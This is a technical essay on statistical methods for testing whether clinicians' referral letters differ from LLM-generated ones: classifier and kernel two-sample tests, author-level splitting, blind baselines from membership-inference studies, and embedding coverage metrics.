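If the engineer used all 10,000 generated training letters alongside the clinicians' 200, a classifier that always answered "generator" would be right 98 percent of the time. Even if a kind of letter were ten times as common among the clinicians' letters, five out of six examples would come from the generator, because there are 50 times as many generated letters. Hediger, Michel and Näf (2019), in *On the Use of Random Forest for Two-Sample Testing*, prove that with unequal numbers a test based on the classifier with the best overall accuracy can miss a real difference however much data there is. To solve this, they average the error rates for the two sources, so that any kind of guessing gives 50 percent, and move the cutoff from 1/2 to the class's share of the training data. Here the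 classifier would answer "clinician" whenever f(z) was above 2 percent.

A simpler solution is to discard items at random from the larger set until the sizes match, as in *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026). The hospital would lose little precision, because the number of clinicians' letters limits it. Extra generated letters shrink only the second term under the square root in Michel and Näf's formula. With 100 test letters by clinicians, even an unlimited number of generated ones would raise the lower end of the interval only from 0.13 to 0.16.

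The formulas above also assume that the test letters are independent, which is doubtful if ten clinicians wrote 20 letters each. Suppose one clinician always closes with "Many thanks for seeing this pleasant lady". If the engineer shuffles individual letters, about ten of this clinician's letters go into the training half and ten into the test half. The classifier can learn the phrase from the first ten and recognize the others by it, which reveals very little about how clinicians in general differ from the generator. The engineer should instead put all the letters from five clinicians in the training half and all the letters from the other five in the test half. Generated letters that share a prompt or patient profile should also stay in the same half. Repeated authorship is common in this kind of data. For example, Pagan and colleagues drew 20 replies from each of 250 Twitter/X users.

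Even after splitting by author, the letters in the test half aren't independent, because a classifier that recognizes one letter by a clinician will probably recognize more by the same person. When each author contributes m letters and the outcomes for one author's letters have correlation ρ, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 20 letters per clinician and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 2.9, so the 100 test letters carry about as much information as 34 independent ones. The lower end of the interval drops from 0.13 to about 0.08. Ten letters from each of twenty clinicians would make a better test set than twenty letters from each of ten.

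### Getting more from a small sample

With only 200 letters by clinicians, the engineer may not want to set half of them aside for testing. Hediger and colleagues avoid the split by using a random forest, a classifier that averages the votes of many decision trees. Each tree trains on a random draw from the letters, so for any given letter, about a third of the trees were trained without it. The votes of those trees give a prediction for that letter as if it were new, so every letter can be used for both training and testing.

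These predictions depend on one another, so the coin-toss calculation no longer applies. Hediger and colleagues use a permutation test instead. They shuffle the labels at random, train a new forest, record its error, and repeat this many times. The shuffled labels have no connection with the texts, so the recorded errors show what chance alone produces. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which the error was at least as low as with the true labels. In their simulations, this detected differences substantially more often than splitting the data did. But if some clinicians wrote several letters each and the engineer shuffles the labels of individual letters, she breaks the link between letters by the same clinician, and the p-value comes out too small.

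Counting right answers also discards information, because a letter with f(z) = 0.51 counts the same as one with f(z) = 0.99. In *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability*, Cai, Goggin and Jiang (2019) instead average the logarithm of f(z)/(1 − f(z)) over one of the two sets. If f(z) is close to the true probability, this average is close to the likelihood ratio, which gives the most powerful test possible. They concede that their proof requires a rather strong and artificial condition on how well the classifier estimates the probabilities. But in their simulation with normally distributed data, their test was more powerful than counting right answers for both kinds of classifier they tried.

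The cutoff of 0.5 can hide a difference that affects few letters. Michel and Näf give an example with two distributions that are identical except that 1 percent of the second comes from somewhere else. They drew 10,000 points from each and used a trained random forest to separate them. With a cutoff of 0.5, the forest did no better than chance (p = 0.65). With a cutoff of 0.7, it assigned 88 points to the second distribution, of which 75 came from the second and only 13 from the first, and the difference was clear (p = 0.0009). An expert set in which 2 of 200 letters describe a condition that the generator never mentions would differ in a similar way, although two letters would be too few for any cutoff to help. Trying many cutoffs on the test letters and reporting the best result exaggerates the difference, so Michel and Näf also provide a bound that allows for the search.

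### Which classifier to use

The result depends heavily on the classifier. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) used 557 pairs of written conversations, each with one conversation between two people and one between a person and an AI system. A classifier based on weighted word counts (TF-IDF) achieved 47 percent accuracy, which is no better than guessing, while DistilBERT achieved 78 percent. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the word-count classifier received only the side of the conversation that might come from an AI, and DistilBERT received both sides. Still, someone who had tried only word counts would have found no difference between the two sets.

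The engineer may try as many classifiers as she likes, as long as she chooses among them using only the training half. If she runs ten on the test letters and reports the best, the chance of at least one false alarm could be as high as 40 percent instead of 5 percent. With 200 training letters, she could reasonably start with logistic regression, which adds up weighted features, in this case word counts or embeddings. She could then try a small language model like BERT.

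### Finding the letters and features behind the result

The classifier's output contains clues about which letters make the two sets differ, and the easiest to interpret is its accuracy on each source. An overall accuracy of 62 percent could mean that the classifier is right about 62 of the 100 letters from each source. It could also mean that the classifier is right about 94 of the generated letters and only 30 of the clinicians', which would suggest that about a third of the clinicians' letters are distinctive and the rest look like the generator's work. The earlier example where only 60 of the 200 letters mention the alarming symptom late would probably produce this second pattern.

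The engineer can sort the letters by their scores f(z). Clinicians' letters with high scores differ most from the generator's output in the ways the classifier has learned, while those with low scores resemble generated letters. Scores for letters in the training half are unreliable because the classifier was trained on them and their labels. She can train a second classifier on the other half and use it to score the first, so that every letter gets a score from a classifier that wasn't trained on it. But a classifier with 62 percent accuracy is often wrong about single letters, so a clinician should read the letters at the top and bottom of the list before anyone relies on the order.

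She can also examine which features the classifier uses. In the experiment with NIPS papers, the network recognized Bayesian papers by word stems such as "markov" and "infer", as one would hope. Pagan and colleagues trained a random forest on interpretable features. Toxic language was among the most important features for nearly all models, while hashtags and emoji mattered mainly on Twitter/X. The hospital's clinicians can use a list like this to judge whether the difference between the two sets is related to urgency.

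Some feature will always rank highest, even when the differences are due to chance. Hediger and colleagues therefore record the highest importance that any feature reaches in each shuffle of the labels, and count a feature as important only if it exceeds nearly all of these values. In one of their simulations, the two distributions differed only in how strongly all five variables correlated with one another. The test detected the difference, but no single variable passed the threshold. For the letters, a difference in how the parts of a case fit together might likewise affect the classifier's accuracy without showing up in any single feature.

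### Kernel tests

Another kind of two-sample test needs no classifier. It starts from a *kernel*, a function k that gives a high value to two similar texts and a low value to two dissimilar ones. If the clinicians and the generator write alike, a clinician's letter should be as similar to a generated letter, on average, as two letters from the same source are to each other. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how far this fails. With x and x′ drawn from P and y and y′ from Q, its square is

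MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2 E[k(x, y)]

In the example with three kinds of letter, let k be 1 if two letters are about the same complaint and 0 otherwise. Two clinicians' letters match with probability 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.34, and two generated letters match with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. A clinician's letter matches a generated one with probability 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.37. So MMD² is 0.34 + 0.58 − 2 × 0.37 = 0.18. Recomputing MMD² after shuffling the "clinician" and "generated" labels shows how large a value could arise by chance.

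*AgentProv* (2026) uses a kernel of this kind to check which language model an AI agent runs on. Two of the agent's actions count as alike only if they are responses to the same prompt template and fall into the same category. Such a kernel is *characteristic*, meaning the MMD is zero only if the distributions over the categories are equal.

A kernel that requires an exact match is useless in practice for whole texts, because no two will be identical. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) use a looser kernel that counts the positions at which two texts have the same token. It can miss some differences even with unlimited data, but it needs far fewer samples to find the ones that matter for their purpose, which was to check whether companies selling access to Meta's Llama models had altered them, for instance by storing the model's numbers less precisely to save money.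 With an average of ten samples for each of 25 prompts, their test detected such changes with a median power of 77.4 percent. It flagged 11 of the 31 commercial services they tested in the summer of 2024.

The hospital could use the same method to check its own comparison. If a company changed the language model after the engineer generated the 10,000 training letters, her fresh sample would come from a different generator without her knowing. To check for this, she can draw 200 of the training letters and test them against the fresh sample with a kernel or a classifier. Unlike in the main comparison, she should hope to find no difference. A kernel that compares tokens position by position is less suitable for clinicians' letters, since one extra word at the start shifts everything after it. A kernel based on embeddings would avoid this problem, but would detect only differences that the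 embedding represents.

Whether a classifier or a kernel test such as MMD works better depends on the data. On the Bayesian and deep-learning papers, Lopez-Paz and Oquab's classifier had a power of 1.00, compared with 0.906 for the standard MMD test and 0.262 for a faster version. On photographs of facial expressions, the standard MMD test did slightly better than the classifier, with 1.00 against 0.997. Hediger and colleagues found that random forests do well when single features differ, and that kernel tests may be preferable when each feature looks the same in both sets but the features combine differently.

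Some recent kernel tests address a slightly different problem. *Black-Box Detection of LLM-Generated Text Using Generalized Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2025) describes R-Detect, which tests whether a text is closer to human-written or machine-generated text. If the hospital suspected that a clinician's letters came from a chatbot, it could use R-Detect to check them, provided it had other letters it knew were written by people.

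The classifier should be the hospital's main test, because the hospital needs the size of the difference more than another p-value. A classifier accuracy of 62 percent gives a bound on the total variation distance, while an MMD² of 0.18 means little by itself and changes with the kernel. However, a kernel test can use all 200 expert-written letters, whereas the classifier needs half of them for training.

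## Differences that have nothing to do with the judgment being tested

An irrelevant difference, such as the curly quotation marks in the earlier example, can hide the difference the hospital is looking for. Suppose all the clinicians' letters have curly marks and all the generated ones have straight marks, and that 60 of the clinicians' 200 letters mention the alarming symptom late, compared with 4 of the 200 generated ones. The hospital is looking for the second difference, but a classifier that uses only the symptom's position can be at most 64 percent accurate, because the total variation distance is only 0.30 − 0.02 = 0.28. If the classifier also has access to the quotation marks, it can classify every letter correctly without using the symptom's position.

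Such differences make the check very easy to pass. The hospital could get the same perfect score if its clinicians did nothing but paste generated letters into a word processor that makes quotation marks curly.

A feature can be relevant even if changing it leaves the right answer the same. Moving the alarming symptom to the end of a letter doesn't make the patient any less ill, but the hospital cares a great deal about where the symptom appears. The engineer should also ask whether the feature predicts the label among the generated letters. Straight quotation marks appear in urgent and routine letters alike, so a model can't use them as a shortcut. Length has no bearing on urgency either, but if the generated urgent letters average 150 words and the routine ones 250, a model may learn that short letters are urgent. Clinicians' letters that break this pattern would then be useful test cases,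 so she shouldn't dismiss the difference in length.

### Style alone separates human text from model text

Even without a giveaway like the quotation marks, a simple classifier can usually tell human and model text apart by style. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* tested this on conversations, introductions to research papers, how-to articles, short stories and news reports, which seven open models wrote from descriptions of human-written ones. A logistic regression trained on 67 linguistic features, such as how often a text uses the past tense, separated human from model text with AUCs from 0.970 for short stories to 0.999 for conversations. The researchers had cut every text to 400–440 tokens and made the spacing and character encoding uniform, so neither length nor layout explains the result. The conversations were probably easiest to classify because the human ones were transcripts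 of real speech.

Similar subject matter doesn't prevent this. In *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026) used 1,400 texts each from the UK and Swedish parliaments, all written before chatbots were common. A language model summarized each text, and a language model then wrote a new text from the summary alone, so both versions covered the same topic. The researchers removed all punctuation and trained a classifier to distinguish the original texts from the generated ones by adding up weights for single words and pairs of words. On single paragraphs, it was right 95.0 percent of the time for the UK and 97.2 percent for Sweden.

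The researchers split the paragraphs at random, so paragraphs from the same document could be in both the training and test sets, which may have raised these figures. But the classifier also did well on later documents. When applied to whole texts from 2021 in the UK and from the 2021–2022 session in Sweden, it wrongly flagged only one in each country.

These classifiers relied on many words. For example, human authors tended to write "UK" and the models "United Kingdom". When Suvanto and colleagues replaced this and several other words in one generated paragraph, its score fell from about 13.6 to 2.94, but it was still classified as generated because the cutoff is zero. The engineer therefore probably can't remove the generator's style by deleting a few characteristic words. Given enough letters, her classifier will probably separate the two sets whatever the clinicians write about.

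### The blind-baseline study

Researchers who study *membership inference* have run into the same problem. A membership inference attack is an attempt to determine whether a particular text was in a model's training data. To evaluate an attack, researchers need texts that were in the training data (members) and texts that weren't (non-members), and the two groups should otherwise be alike. Developers of large models rarely provide a suitable set of non-members, so researchers usually assemble one afterwards from similar sources.

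*Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) examined eight such collections using "blind" methods, which don't use the model. One method checks the dates mentioned in a text. Another trains a classifier on word counts from 80 percent of the texts and tests it on the rest. A third searches for words or strings of characters that occur in some members and almost no non-members. If members and non-members were alike, none of these methods could beat chance. On all eight collections, a blind method beat the best published attack, even though the attacks could query the model. The margin was less than one percentage point on three of the eight, but even a tie would have undermined the attacks' results, because a method that doesn't use the model can't detect what the model has memorized.

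The largest gap was on WikiMIA, which consists of Wikipedia pages about events. The members date from before 2017 and the non-members from 2023 or later. Das and colleagues set each method's cutoff so that it wrongly flagged 5 percent of non-members, then counted how many members it caught. The best published attack caught 43.2 percent, the date check 52.3 percent, and the word-count classifier 94.7 percent. Subtracting the 5 percent from the 94.7 percent gives a lower bound of about 0.90 on the total variation distance.

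The researchers who built another collection, LAION-MI, tried hard to match the two groups. The collection contains captioned pictures from the Web. The members' captions were mostly in English, while the non-members came from a similar collection in other languages. The researchers translated the non-members' captions into English and applied the same picture-quality filter to both groups. They then trained a classifier on the captions and used it to select a subset where the groups were hard to tell apart. A plot of this subset suggested a close match.

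Das and colleagues then looked for single characters that were more common in the members' captions. A non-breaking space, which looks like an ordinary space, appeared in 0.30 percent of members' captions and in no non-members' captions, because the translation model couldn't produce one. Some members' captions also contained stray Russian letters. The blind method combined many such strings. With 1 percent of non-members wrongly flagged, it caught 8.9 percent of members, while the best attack caught 2.5 percent. The builders had made the groups similar on average, but a minority of captions remained easy to recognize.

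In a third collection, BookMIA, the members are passages from books that GPT-3 had memorized, and the non-members come from books first published in 2023 or later. The word-count classifier reached an AUC of 91.4 percent, compared with 88.0 for the best attack. Part of the classifier's score could come from recognizing an author or the names of a book's characters, so Das and colleagues repeated the test with no author appearing in both the training and test sets. The AUC fell to 80.3 percent. This easy control removed more than a quarter of the classifier's lead over chance, though the classifier still did far better than guessing.

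The hospital has to apply these results carefully because it wants its two sets to differ in the right respects, whereas the membership researchers wanted their two groups to be alike and any way of telling them apart was a defect. The study shows that a classifier can get a high score from traces that nobody intended, even when careful people have tried to remove them.

### Controls and what they may destroy

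The engineer can remove some irrelevant differences before she compares the letters, but she should edit only copies. The hospital should still test its trained model on the clinicians' originals.

**Matching length and format.** She can convert both sets to the same quotation marks, spacing and layout. This is easy and rarely does harm, but it is also easy to miss some differences. Das and colleagues examined a collection of books from Project Gutenberg, an online library. The collection's builders had matched the publication years of the two groups, but the library had changed its standard preface over time, so links that had ended in ".htm" later ended in ".html". Using such traces, the blind method identified 55.1 percent of members at a false-positive rate of 1 percent. It still identified 16.6 percent when Das and colleagues used only the text of the books.

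Length is harder to match. If the engineer cuts every letter to 100 words, she deletes any alarming symptom that comes later, which is the difference the hospital most wants to find. Pairing each clinician's letter with a generated one of similar length would be better. Some of the shortest letters may have no match, and she should report how many she left out, since they may be among the most unusual in the set.

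A language model from a different company could rewrite all 400 letters in the same plain style, which should remove most favorite phrases and much of the difference in sentence structure. It has to rewrite both sets, because rewriting only one can leave traces, as translation did in LAION-MI, where only the non-members were translated. Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, had GPT-4 paraphrase one set of texts and compared the paraphrases with the originals. A word-count classifier reached an AUC of 76.2 percent and a small neural network 99.0 percent, partly because GPT-4 often used words such as "remarkable" and "moreover".

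If the same model rewrites both sets with the same instructions and isn't told where each letter came from, the total variation distance between them can't increase, for the same reason that merging letters into broader kinds can't increase it. A difference that survives rewriting was therefore already present in the originals. But a difference that disappears may have been important. To make the letters read better, the rewriting model may put the main complaint at the top, moving the alarming symptom to the first sentence in all 400 letters. The clinicians' letters would probably lose more than the generated ones. Suvanto and colleagues cite earlier research in which language models rephrased human-written text more heavily than text by other language models.

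The engineer can reduce each letter to a table of the patient's age, symptoms and their duration, test results and current medicines, then train the classifier on the tables instead of the prose. This removes almost all differences in wording. Clinicians can also understand a finding such as "weight loss never appears in the generated letters" without further interpretation.

A table records only what its designer thought to include. If it has no column for where in the letter the alarming symptom appears, the 60 letters that mention it late look the same as the rest in the table. The table may also lose hedges ("probably just a strain, but") and the order in which events happened. If the extraction model misreads the clinicians' abbreviations, the tables may differ even though the letters contain the same facts, so somebody should check a sample from each set by hand.

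**Splitting by author and topic.** The previous section explained why all letters by one clinician should stay in the same half of the data, and the BookMIA result shows how much this can matter. Letters about the same patient or illness can cause a similar problem. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a model on some of one blogger's posts, shuffled the remaining posts, and compared two groups of them. Their classifier still reached an AUC of 52.0 to 58.6 percent, which tended to be higher when they took more passages from each post. They attribute the difference to the posts' separate subjects. An AUC of 55 percent between clinicians and generator would be weak evidence, since two samples of one person's writing can differ by that much.

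Splitting by topic can hide a gap in the generator's coverage, a problem that splitting by author mostly avoids. Suppose the clinicians write about unexplained weight loss and the generator never does. If the engineer puts all the letters on weight loss in the test half, the classifier never sees one during training and can't learn that they come from clinicians. She should run the comparison with and without the topic split, and count the topics in each set separately.

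None of these controls shows whether the comparison could still detect a relevant difference. To find out, the engineer can generate another 400 letters, divide them at random into two groups of 200, and move the alarming symptom to the end in 60 letters of one group. The best possible classifier would then identify a letter's group correctly about 65 percent of the time. If her classifier can't tell the groups apart, it could also miss such a difference in the clinicians' letters.

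She should plant the change before the letters go through the controls. If the classifier detects it in the raw letters but not in the rewritten ones, the rewriting has removed it. She can also plant curly quotation marks, which the classifier should no longer detect after she makes the format uniform. The planted differences don't damage the real comparison, but they test only for the kinds of difference she thought to plant. A classifier that detects a moved symptom may still miss a contradiction between the symptoms and the test results.

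If the engineer repeats the whole procedure many times, shuffling the "clinician" and "generated" labels each time, the test should find a difference in only about 5 percent of the repetitions. A higher rate means that the procedure is faulty. For example, she may have used all 400 letters to pick the most distinctive words before splitting the letters into training and test halves. The test letters would then have influenced the choice of words, so the classifier could beat chance even with random labels.

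To check whether the classifier recognizes individual clinicians, which shuffling single letters won't reveal, she can take the clinicians' letters alone, randomly assign five clinicians to group A and the other five to group B, and run the test on those labels. If the classifier often separates the groups, she has probably let letters by the same clinician into both halves. Even if the test passes both kinds of shuffle, the classifier may still be relying on quotation marks, because shuffling guards only against chance and faulty procedure.

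### Measuring what irrelevant features achieve by themselves

Some irrelevant differences will survive all of this, and membership researchers now use blind baselines to measure how much they contribute. In *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models*, Wahdany, Cresswell and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model that makes predictions from tables had been trained on a given table. For one model, their method distinguished tables used in training from other tables with an AUC of 0.99. As a blind baseline, they ran the same test on a model that had never been trained on any of the tables. The AUC was still 0.69, which must have come from differences between the tables themselves. For another model, the AUC was 0.54 and the blind baseline was 0.56, so the method had found no sign of memorization.

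The engineer could train one classifier only on features that the clinicians consider irrelevant, such as punctuation, greetings and average word length, and a second on those features plus the extracted facts. If the first is right 60 percent of the time and the second 72 percent, the facts add information that the irrelevant features lack. Zhao and colleagues used a similar pair of classifiers, one with the text alone and one that also had signs of memorization. On passages that the model had been trained on, the extra information raised the AUC from 53.8 to 55.6 percent. On other passages by the same author, it made almost no difference (53.8 and 53.9 percent).

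The comparison fails if irrelevant features alone separate the two sets too well. When Zhao and colleagues used the GPT-4 paraphrases, which were almost perfectly separable from the originals, the second classifier gained no detectable advantage even on passages the model had been trained on. In the hospital's case, a first classifier that could see the quotation marks would always be right, so the second could not improve on it. The engineer should therefore remove the obvious irrelevant differences first and measure only the differences that remain.

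### A data engine for legal communications

Antunes, Schmith and colleagues build several of these controls into the generator in *Narrow Decision Models* (October 2026). Their small model is meant to read court communications and decide, for instance, which unit of a public legal office should handle each one and how urgent it is. Most of its training data is synthetic. For each synthetic communication, their program first sets the facts, such as the type of legal act, the deadline and whether there is an injunction. It then derives the labels from the facts using fixed rules and assembles the text from templates and phrases, which they call seed material.

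To look for shortcuts, they train a classifier on surface features alone, such as length, metadata and the presence of a certain phrase, and test whether it predicts a label better than it does when the labels are shuffled (a permutation null). If it does, they rewrite the seed material. They also plant shortcuts on purpose to check that the test can find them. They divide the seed material into training, validation, selection and test parts that share no items or paraphrases, so a model that memorizes the training phrases gains nothing on the test part.

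This test shows whether surface features predict the label within the synthetic data, whereas the hospital's classifier shows whether two sets of letters differ. The engineer needs both results. If a feature differs between the clinicians' letters and the generated ones but doesn't predict urgency among the generated letters, no shortcut can depend on that feature alone, and she has a good reason to treat the difference as irrelevant. If a feature does predict urgency among the generated letters, it is probably an artifact, and she can check whether the clinicians' letters break the pattern. But the test would catch the first-sentence rule only if the surface features included the symptom's position.

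The four-way division also protects less than it seems to. Antunes and colleagues drafted the seed material with the help of a language model, and no legal expert had reviewed it when they published. Even if the parts have no phrases in common, they may all reflect that model's habits, such as which facts it tends to mention together. In that respect, their test part resembles a fresh generated sample. They acknowledge that their checks "cannot certify realism" and that only real data can show whether the model works.

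### Style may be part of the judgment

All of these controls assume that style can be separated from judgment, but an expert might object that knowing what to leave out is part of the skill. Take a letter that reads "Painless jaundice for two weeks, 6 kg weight loss, please see." A generator would probably write a longer letter and add that these symptoms raise concern about pancreatic cancer. A word count would measure only the difference in length, but the generated letter also states the conclusion. The clinician's letter leaves the reader to draw it, which is what the hospital wants to test. A model that rewrote the short letter for clarity might add the conclusion and ruin the test case.

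It can also be unclear whether a difference in grammar has anything to do with the judgment being tested. In *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, nearly all the models used the past tense less than people did. In a referral letter, this could be just a habit of style, or it could mean that the generator lists current symptoms and leaves out how the illness developed. Counting past-tense verbs isn't enough to tell which.

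I think the objection is correct about terseness and choice of detail, but it applies less to some other features. Using a curly quotation mark or writing "Many thanks for seeing this pleasant lady" takes no clinical skill. Before running the classifier, the hospital could ask its clinicians to sort the features into those that matter to the judgment being tested, those that don't and those that might. The engineer would remove only those that don't, and report results with and without those that might.

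Antunes and colleagues handle a similar problem with a rule they call conditional legitimacy. If the legal office isn't a party to a case, the communication probably doesn't concern it, so the rule allows this feature to predict that label and no other. They then look only at communications that share the feature, and check that the text can predict the label but metadata alone can't. The engineer could likewise accept that clinicians write shorter letters, and compare only letters of about the same length. If the extracted facts still separate the two sets, the sets differ in more than length. If the generator never writes letters as short as the clinicians' letters, this comparison isn't possible, and a clinician will have to read the short letters and judge whether their brevity makes the case harder to assess.

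## Distance and coverage in embedding space

The classifier's scores for single letters are unreliable, but the engineer can use embeddings to measure how far each of the clinicians' letters lies from the generated ones. She doesn't have to train anything, so she can use all 200 letters.

### Nearest-neighbour distance and its two baselines

A common way to compare two embeddings is the *cosine distance*, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them. It is 0 if they point in the same direction, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they point in opposite directions. For each clinician's letter, the engineer computes the distance to every letter in the fresh generated sample and keeps the smallest, called the *nearest-neighbour distance*.

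Suppose these distances average 0.18. That figure can't be interpreted on its own, because it depends on the embedding model and on how similar referral letters are in general. One baseline is the average distance from a generated letter to the nearest other generated letter. If that is 0.17, the clinicians' letters are about as close to the generator's output as its own letters are to each other, so the engineer has no evidence from this comparison that they lie outside its distribution. If it is 0.06, the clinicians' letters are unusually far from the generator's output.

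The other baseline is the average distance from a clinician's letter to the nearest letter by a different clinician. If that is 0.05, the clinicians' letters form a tight group and probably differ from the generated letters in the same way, which could be as trivial as a standard greeting. If it is 0.30, the clinicians' letters are scattered, and most of them lie closer to a generated letter than to any other clinician's letter, so they are probably unusual in many different ways.

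All three averages need pools of about the same size, because the nearest letter in a pool of 10,000 will be closer than the nearest in a pool of 200, whoever wrote them.

*Human Texts Are Outliers* shows how much the second baseline can matter. It reports average cosine distances between pairs of texts, rather than nearest-neighbour distances, in two collections. One contains ordinary texts by people and by 27 language models, and the other includes texts altered to fool detectors, for example with paraphrases or misspellings.

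| Average cosine distance | Ordinary texts | Collection with altered texts |
|---|---|---|
| Among model texts | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Among human texts | 0.47 | 0.87 |
| Between human and model texts | 1.60 | 0.79 |

In the collection with altered texts, the human texts were scattered, lying farther from one another (0.87) than from the model texts. The distance between the two groups was four times the distance among model texts, so using only the latter as a baseline would wrongly suggest that the human texts form a separate group far away.

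The 1.60 for ordinary texts is hard to attribute to the texts alone. Together, the three figures in that column imply that the average human text and the average model text point in almost exactly opposite directions. An embedding model trained to push the two groups apart would produce this. The researchers' embedding model was trained with a contrastive loss, which pulls some pairs of texts together and pushes others apart, so the training probably explains much of the figure.

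Another of their experiments is better evidence that model texts are more compact than human texts. They trained a detector to place one group's texts close to a central point, and used the distance from that point to recognize outliers. The AUC was 93.8 percent when model texts were the central group and human texts were the outliers, and 69.6 percent when the roles were reversed.

### Precision, recall, density and coverage

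An average distance can hide the fact that half the letters lie close to the generator's output and the other half far away. Developers of image generators use measures that count items instead of averaging distances. *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (Naeem, Oh and colleagues, 2020) compares "improved" precision and recall, which come from a 2019 paper by Tuomas Kynkäänniemi and others, with density and coverage, which it proposes as replacements.

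For this use, let x₁ to x_N be the clinicians' letters and y₁ to y_M the generated ones. Every letter has a neighbourhood, which reaches as far as its k-th nearest letter from the same source. Write r(x) or r(y) for that radius and d for distance. Then

precision = share of generated letters y_j with d(y_j, x_i) ≤ r(x_i) for at least one i

recall = share of clinicians' letters x_i with d(x_i, y_j) ≤ r(y_j) for at least one j

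density = (1 / kM) × number of pairs (i, j) with d(y_j, x_i) ≤ r(x_i)

coverage = share of clinicians' letters x_i with d(x_i, y_j) ≤ r(x_i) for at least one j

Developers of generators want high values for all four metrics. The hospital wants low recall and coverage, since both measure the share of the clinicians' letters that have generated letters nearby. Precision and density measure how realistic the generated letters are, which is useful to know about training data but doesn't show whether the clinicians' letters lie outside the generator's distribution.

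Recall has a serious flaw, because a single outlier among the generated letters can inflate it. Suppose k is 1 and the letters lie on a line, with the generated letters at 0, 1, 2 and 30 and the clinicians' letters at 10, 11, 12 and 13. For the outlier at 30, the nearest generated letter is at 2, so its neighbourhood has a radius of 28 and contains all four clinicians' letters. Recall is therefore 100 percent, although the generator wrote nothing near them. Coverage is zero, because it uses the neighbourhoods of the clinicians' letters, which have a radius of 1 and contain no generated letters.

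Density has a different problem, which Fox, Swarup and Adiga (2025) derive mathematically in *A Unifying Information-theoretic Perspective on Evaluating Generative Models*. Density estimates how common each kind of letter is in the generator's output relative to the clinicians' letters, then averages this ratio over the clinicians' letters. In the earlier example with three kinds of letter, the ratio is 70/40 for chest pain, 30/30 for breathlessness and 0/30 for weight loss. The average is 0.4 × 1.75 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 1, the same value as for identical distributions, because the extra chest pain letters offset the missing weight loss letters. With enough data, density approaches 1 for any generator that stays within the range of what clinicians write. Coverage in this example would approach 0.70, because no generated letter comes near the 30 percent about weight loss.

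### The coverage to expect from identical distributions

Coverage also has a known expected value when the two distributions are the same. Take one clinician's letter and rank the other 399 letters by their distance from it. With k = 5, the letter is uncovered if its five nearest letters are all by clinicians. If clinicians and generator write alike, every ranking is equally likely, and the chance of this is

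199/399 × 198/398 × 197/397 × 196/396 × 195/395 ≈ 0.030

So the expected coverage is 0.970. For N clinicians' letters and M generated ones, Naeem and colleagues give the formula

E[coverage] = 1 − [(N − 1)(N − 2) … (N − k)] / [(M + N − 1)(M + N − 2) … (M + N − k)]

When N and M are equal and large, this is close to 1 − 1/2ᵏ. The formula doesn't depend on the shape of the distributions or on how many dimensions the embedding has. No such formula exists for precision and recall, whose expected values depend on the kind of data.

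Suppose the engineer observes a coverage of 0.35. Then 130 of the clinicians' letters have no generated letter in their neighbourhood, when she would expect about six. Before she attributes this to the generator, she should rule out authorship as the cause. If ten clinicians wrote 20 letters each, a letter's five nearest neighbours may all be by the same clinician who wrote it, and it would be uncovered whatever the generator wrote. She can avoid this by measuring each letter's neighbourhood using only letters by the other nine clinicians, which raises the expected coverage slightly, to about 0.98.

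If the result is still 0.35, the generator misses some regions or rarely writes there. Two very different generators could produce the same figure:

- A *narrow* generator writes only letters like 35 percent of the clinicians' letters. It covers those and none of the others.
- A *scattered* generator writes letters like all of the clinicians', but only 9 percent of the time. The rest of its output resembles nothing that a clinician would write. Only 18 of its 200 letters matter, and the formula with M = 18 gives an expected coverage of 0.35.

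The engineer can tell the narrow generator from the scattered one by computing coverage with the 10,000 training letters instead of the fresh sample. The narrow generator's coverage stays at about 0.35. The scattered generator has written 900 letters like the clinicians', so its coverage rises to over 0.99. Its training letters therefore include examples close to nearly all the test letters, while the narrow generator's include none close to about 65 percent of them.

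If the two distributions were identical, expected coverage with 10,000 generated letters would be almost exactly 1. The chance that a given letter is uncovered would be 2.7 in a billion, so even one uncovered letter deserves attention. But high coverage is then weak evidence that the distributions match, because a generator can write a kind of letter at a tenth of the clinicians' rate and still cover it. The fresh sample of 200 is better for comparing the distributions, and the full training set for finding letters unlike anything the model has seen.

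### Evidence from tests of computer code

The practical effect of such gaps is easier to study in code, where a program is either right or wrong. In *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined the test suites that developers use to check programs written by language models. They took programs that had passed the tests of LiveCodeBench, a benchmark whose tests come largely from a language model, and submitted them to LeetCode, a programming site with its own tests. Of these programs, 20 percent of those for medium problems and 40 percent of those for hard problems failed LeetCode's tests.

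Human mistakes were even harder to catch. When the researchers plotted errors by similarity, language models' errors clustered tightly, while human programmers' errors spread widely. The researchers collected 1,840 programming contest problems, with an average of about 37 wrong human solutions each. When a language model wrote 50 complete tests per problem, the tests often caught fewer than 60 percent of the wrong solutions. They caught every known wrong solution for fewer than 10 percent of the problems.

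Their own method, SAGA, has a language model study correct and incorrect human solutions before it writes tests. They compared it with random inputs in the style of LiveCodeBench on 270 recent problems, again with 50 tests per problem:

| Method | Wrong human solutions caught | Problems with every wrong solution caught |
|---|---|---|
| Random inputs | 81.1% | 16.7% |
| SAGA, correct solutions only | 88.0% | 26.1% |
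| SAGA | 90.6% | 32.6% |

Tailoring tests to known mistakes can't fully explain why SAGA did better, because the version that used only correct solutions still clearly beat random inputs.

Adding more tests of the same kind helps less and less, because they tend to catch the same errors. If a single test catches an error with probability p, and the tests' results have an average correlation ρ, Ma and colleagues estimate that even unlimited tests catch only a share of about

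1 − (1 − p)^(1/ρ)

With p = 0.2 and ρ = 0.1, this is 89 percent. However many such tests there are, they count for no more than ten independent ones. The correction for several letters by the same clinician uses the same reasoning.

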